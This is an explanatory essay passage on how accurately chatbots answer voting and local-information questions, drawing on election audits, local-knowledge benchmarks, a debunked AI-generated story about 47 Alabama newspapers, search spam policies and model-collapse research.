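Chatbots make mistakes even about voting rules, where official pages exist for almost every question a voter might ask. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter needed, and 12% were wrong or out of date. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. DeepSeek relied on information from earlier elections in 20% of its English answers.

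In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete. In the newspaper audit, the detector flagged a much larger share of non-English articles, mostly Spanish, as AI-written than of English ones. Spanish-speaking residents may therefore see more automated news and have a less reliable way to check it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% in English. The researchers ran each prompt once, collected most answers through developer interfaces instead of the apps people use, and chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, so the results aren't a national error rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections. Forum AI's questions weren't limited to voting procedures, and it counted a long answer as wrong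 if it contained a single error, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions.

ISD also asked leading questions based on false claims about topics like noncitizen voting and hacked voting machines. No chatbot affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time. This result looks very different from the BBC test's, probably because journalists and officials had debunked the election claims many times, while nobody is likely to have debunked a false report about a crossing gate.

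In October 2026 OpenAI put voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, directly into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Democracy Works compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials, and monitors changes throughout the election period. This is a sensible way to deal with outdated pages, and it depends on people checking the information. No similar service covers the decisions of 3,000 county governments.

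### Do chatbots know less about small places?

Two studies have tested chatbots on local knowledge more broadly. *LocalBench* (2025) asked models questions about American counties, drawn from census statistics, local Reddit discussions and regional news. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on questions that required working with numbers. Newer models would probably do better. Web search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but reduced the GPT models' accuracy by 11.4%. The GPT models' searches may have returned pages about the wrong place or year.

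*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) tested models on information about venues in five cities. GPT-4o mini gave false information 35.2% of the time, and the much newer GPT-6 Luna 24.3%. The models also left out most of what was there. A measure of omission stayed above 90% for the newer models, and web search significantly increased it in three cities. Accuracy and coverage varied between neighbourhoods according to population density and residents' education and income.

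If models describe some parts of a large city worse than others, they are unlikely to describe a thinly populated county well. But this is an inference from city neighbourhoods, and a direct test would compare counties that have a newspaper with similar counties that have none. Researchers would need to take their questions from official minutes, because questions drawn from news stories, like those in the BBC test, could only be about places where somebody had written a story.

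### The story of the 47 newspapers

A data void can mislead people too. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and media, published a post called *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*. He based it on an article in an outlet called The Editorial, under the byline Elena Marchetti. According to the article, the founder of a conservative media company bought 47 small weeklies in Alabama and replaced much of their staff with AI. The article said that subscriptions fell, printers refused the work, and all 47 papers closed, leaving 43 poor communities without local news.

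The article included details that usually suggest a reporter has visited. Evelyn Petty, a retired teacher in Grove Hill, population 1,800, supposedly wrote a newsletter, printed it at home and handed it out at the post office. "It's not a newspaper," the article quoted her as saying. "But it's something." It said she had 73 subscribers, who paid $20 a year, and that she lost money on every issue.

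After a reader, Damon Kiesow, alerted Werdmuller to problems with the article, Werdmuller added a correction at the top of his post. He wrote that The Editorial appeared to be a fully AI-generated newsroom, that the story did not seem to be real, and that some of the papers listed in it still appeared to exist. He also doubted that The Editorial's journalists were real people, and he could not work out who ran the site or why.

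Werdmuller had recently joined the board of Tiny News Collective, which supports people starting local newsrooms, and he knew founders who had done what Petty was supposed to be doing. The story may have been easier for him to believe because it matched his experience and the research on what happens when papers close. Comparing it with other figures might have raised doubts. Illinois lost 30 papers in the Medill Local News Initiative's latest count, and researchers and reporters noticed. The closure of 47 papers at one Alabama company would also have been hard to miss, yet the article's headline claimed that "No One Noticed".

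He corrected the mistake readily, was generous to the person who caught it, and left the original text in place so readers could see what he had got wrong, which is better practice than deleting it. But the post's title still states that the chain tried to replace 47 newspapers, and a search tool that used only titles and short extracts might treat it as a second source for The Editorial's story. There is no evidence that a chatbot has done so. A person who searched for the story could make the same mistake, and would have some reason to trust a named writer with relevant experience over an unknown website.

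### What search companies' rules do

Google has rules against some of this. Since March 2024, its spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people. They also prohibit buying an expired web address and filling it with low-value text to benefit from its old reputation. Sites that break the rules can rank lower or disappear from the results. In April 2024, Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but outsiders cannot check this figure.

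Google's rules concern a page's purpose and don't ban AI-written text. An automated summary of a county meeting could be acceptable, and should be if it is accurate. But Google's systems have to infer the purpose from the pages, which is hard when a content farm and a struggling local publisher both put out dozens of short articles a day.

The fake Daily Tidings in Oregon seems to have broken both rules, but it was still publishing about nine months after they took effect. It may have ranked poorly in search by then, but it was reporters who exposed it.

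Lowering a page's rank works best when there are better pages to put above it. If a misleading article is the only one about a school board candidate, it may still rank first after a penalty. Removing it is often better, but the resident would then find nothing about the candidate. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines display a warning when a topic has few reliable sources and pass that warning on to chatbots. Some search engines already show such warnings, though inconsistently.

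Google's rules also don't bind other companies' search tools. *Synthetic Sources?* examined the pages that chatbots cited. Of those the researchers could read, the Pangram detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT, though these four figures may be a little low because some seem to include pages that the researchers couldn't read. Of the AI-generated pages, 97.1% were on sites outside the 25 that the chatbots cited most.

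The audit used general questions, and an AI-written page can be correct. Pangram also missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, assuming that all of those articles were AI-generated. But the audit shows that current chatbots use AI-written pages as sources, and that some use them much more than others.

### Copies of copies

A separate fear is that future models will learn from this text. An AI site could rewrite a newspaper's story, another site could rewrite that version, and a company could then train its next model on all three. The evidence that this causes harm is much weaker than the evidence on retrieval.

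In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text that its previous version had written. By the ninth round, a passage that started with medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. Rare information tended to disappear first. This is a concern for small places, because the name of a county's road commissioner may appear on only a few pages.

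But the experiment replaced most or all of the human text in each round, which AI companies don't do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models did not deteriorate this way if the new text was added to the original human text. The web is closer to their experiment, although local newspaper archives sometimes vanish.

So far, models have improved while the amount of AI text online has grown. In the study of five cities, for instance, newer models gave less false information than older ones. Models could still be losing knowledge about particular small towns, and such a loss would hardly affect a general test. Researchers could check for this by asking successive models the same local questions with web search turned off.

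For recent events, search matters more than training. In the BBC test, chatbots answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Guessing at random would have given 20%. A publisher can also fix a web page in an afternoon, and the next search may find the corrected version. A false story learned in training would remain in the model until the company changed the model. Until then, a chatbot could override the story only if someone had published an accurate page for it to find.
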